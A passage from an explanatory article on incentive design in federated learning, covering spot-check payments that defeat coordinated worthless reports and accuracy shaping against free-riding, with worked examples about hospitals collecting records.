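Researchers already knew that participants could agree on worthless reports, which *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* calls an "Achilles heel" of peer prediction. Deducting chance agreement works against constant answers and independent noise, but not against a signal that everyone can see and that varies from question to question. In federated learning, the server sends such a signal to every client in every round.

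### Spot checks

Gao and colleagues propose that the organiser pay each participant, with probability p, according to how well their report agrees with a trusted one, and otherwise pay a fixed amount. Participants' payments no longer depend on one another, so they gain nothing by coordinating. Honest work is the best choice when p times the extra payment for an honest report exceeds the cost of producing it.

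For example, suppose the server sometimes trains on its own data and compares signs, its errors are like an honest client's, and each point is worth 100,000. An honest client earns 32,000 when checked and a replayer earns 24,000. If training costs 1,000 per round, the server needs to check each client in at least one round in eight.

Paying by peer prediction in the unchecked rounds does not reduce the number of checks needed. Gao and colleagues prove that, for the mechanisms they examined, making honesty the outcome the whole group prefers takes at least as many checks as making it each member's best choice under fixed payments. A grading system of this kind worked for three years in a large class.

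Checks require someone who can produce the trusted report. Teaching assistants can grade an essay, but a server needs representative data and the computing power to train on it, and a consortium of hospitals may have set out to work without these. Checks also fail if a signal that takes no effort is as good as one that does. If a replay has fewer wrong signs than an honest update, more frequent checks only make replaying more profitable.

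### Paying with a better model

Sign agreement determines only the payment, and a free-rider that earns nothing still receives the model. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) uses the model itself as the reward. It assumes that each participant wants accuracy and pays a fixed cost for every record it collects. It also assumes that all records come from the same source, so only their number matters.

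Suppose a model trained on m records has an accuracy of 1 − 2/√m, and each record costs as much to collect as 0.001 of accuracy is worth. A hospital working alone collects 100 records, because the next one would cost more than it adds. Its accuracy is 0.8 and its cost is 0.1, so its net benefit is 0.7. If eight such hospitals share all their data, they still collect only 100 records in total, because none of them gains by adding to a pool of that size. Karimireddy and colleagues call this catastrophic free-riding. When costs differ, only the participant with the lowest cost collects anything.

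Their remedy, accuracy shaping, gives a participant with up to 100 records a model no better than it could have trained alone. Beyond that, each extra record brings added accuracy worth slightly more than the record costs to collect, until the participant receives the full joint model. The server can weaken a model by training it on fewer records or adding noise to it. In the example, each hospital now collects about 256 records, about 2,050 in total, and all eight get a model with an accuracy of 0.956. In theory the server never has to hand out a weakened model, because the threat of receiving one is enough to make participants collect the extra records.

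Under accuracy shaping, each hospital has a net benefit of 0.956 − 0.256 = 0.7, the same as if it had worked alone. Under plain sharing, a hospital that collected nothing had a net benefit of 0.8. Accuracy shaping maximises the amount of data, and the gain goes to the people who use the model. That suits the paper's main example, a government that wants makers of self-driving cars to share their data to make roads safer. A consortium that builds a model for its own members might prefer a less demanding rule.

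The case for accuracy shaping is stronger when no hospital could afford the model alone. If each record cost 0.05 instead, a single hospital would lose money however many records it collected, so it would collect none, and plain sharing would not change that. With accuracy shaping, the eight hospitals could collect about 132 records and reach an accuracy of about 0.83. But everyone contributing nothing would also be a stable outcome, so Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the organiser commit some data of its own first.

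The server must know how accuracy depends on the number of records and what each participant pays to collect one. Karimireddy and colleagues also treat the case where only the participants know their costs, so the organiser has to give up something to make honest reports worthwhile. *FACT or Fiction* (2024) examines whether truthful mechanisms can eliminate free-riding in federated learning.

The scheme also treats records as interchangeable, so a hospital with 50 rare cases would receive a poor model no matter how much those cases improved everyone else's. It also depends on the records being genuine. A hospital gains nothing by opening a second account, because it needs the model only once, but it could gain by padding its dataset with copies if the server did not notice them. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that participants send their data to the server, and they acknowledge that keeping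 the data private would require a separate way to detect fakes. In federated learning the server sees only a reported count, so a free-rider that claimed 256 records would receive the same model as a hospital that had collected 256.
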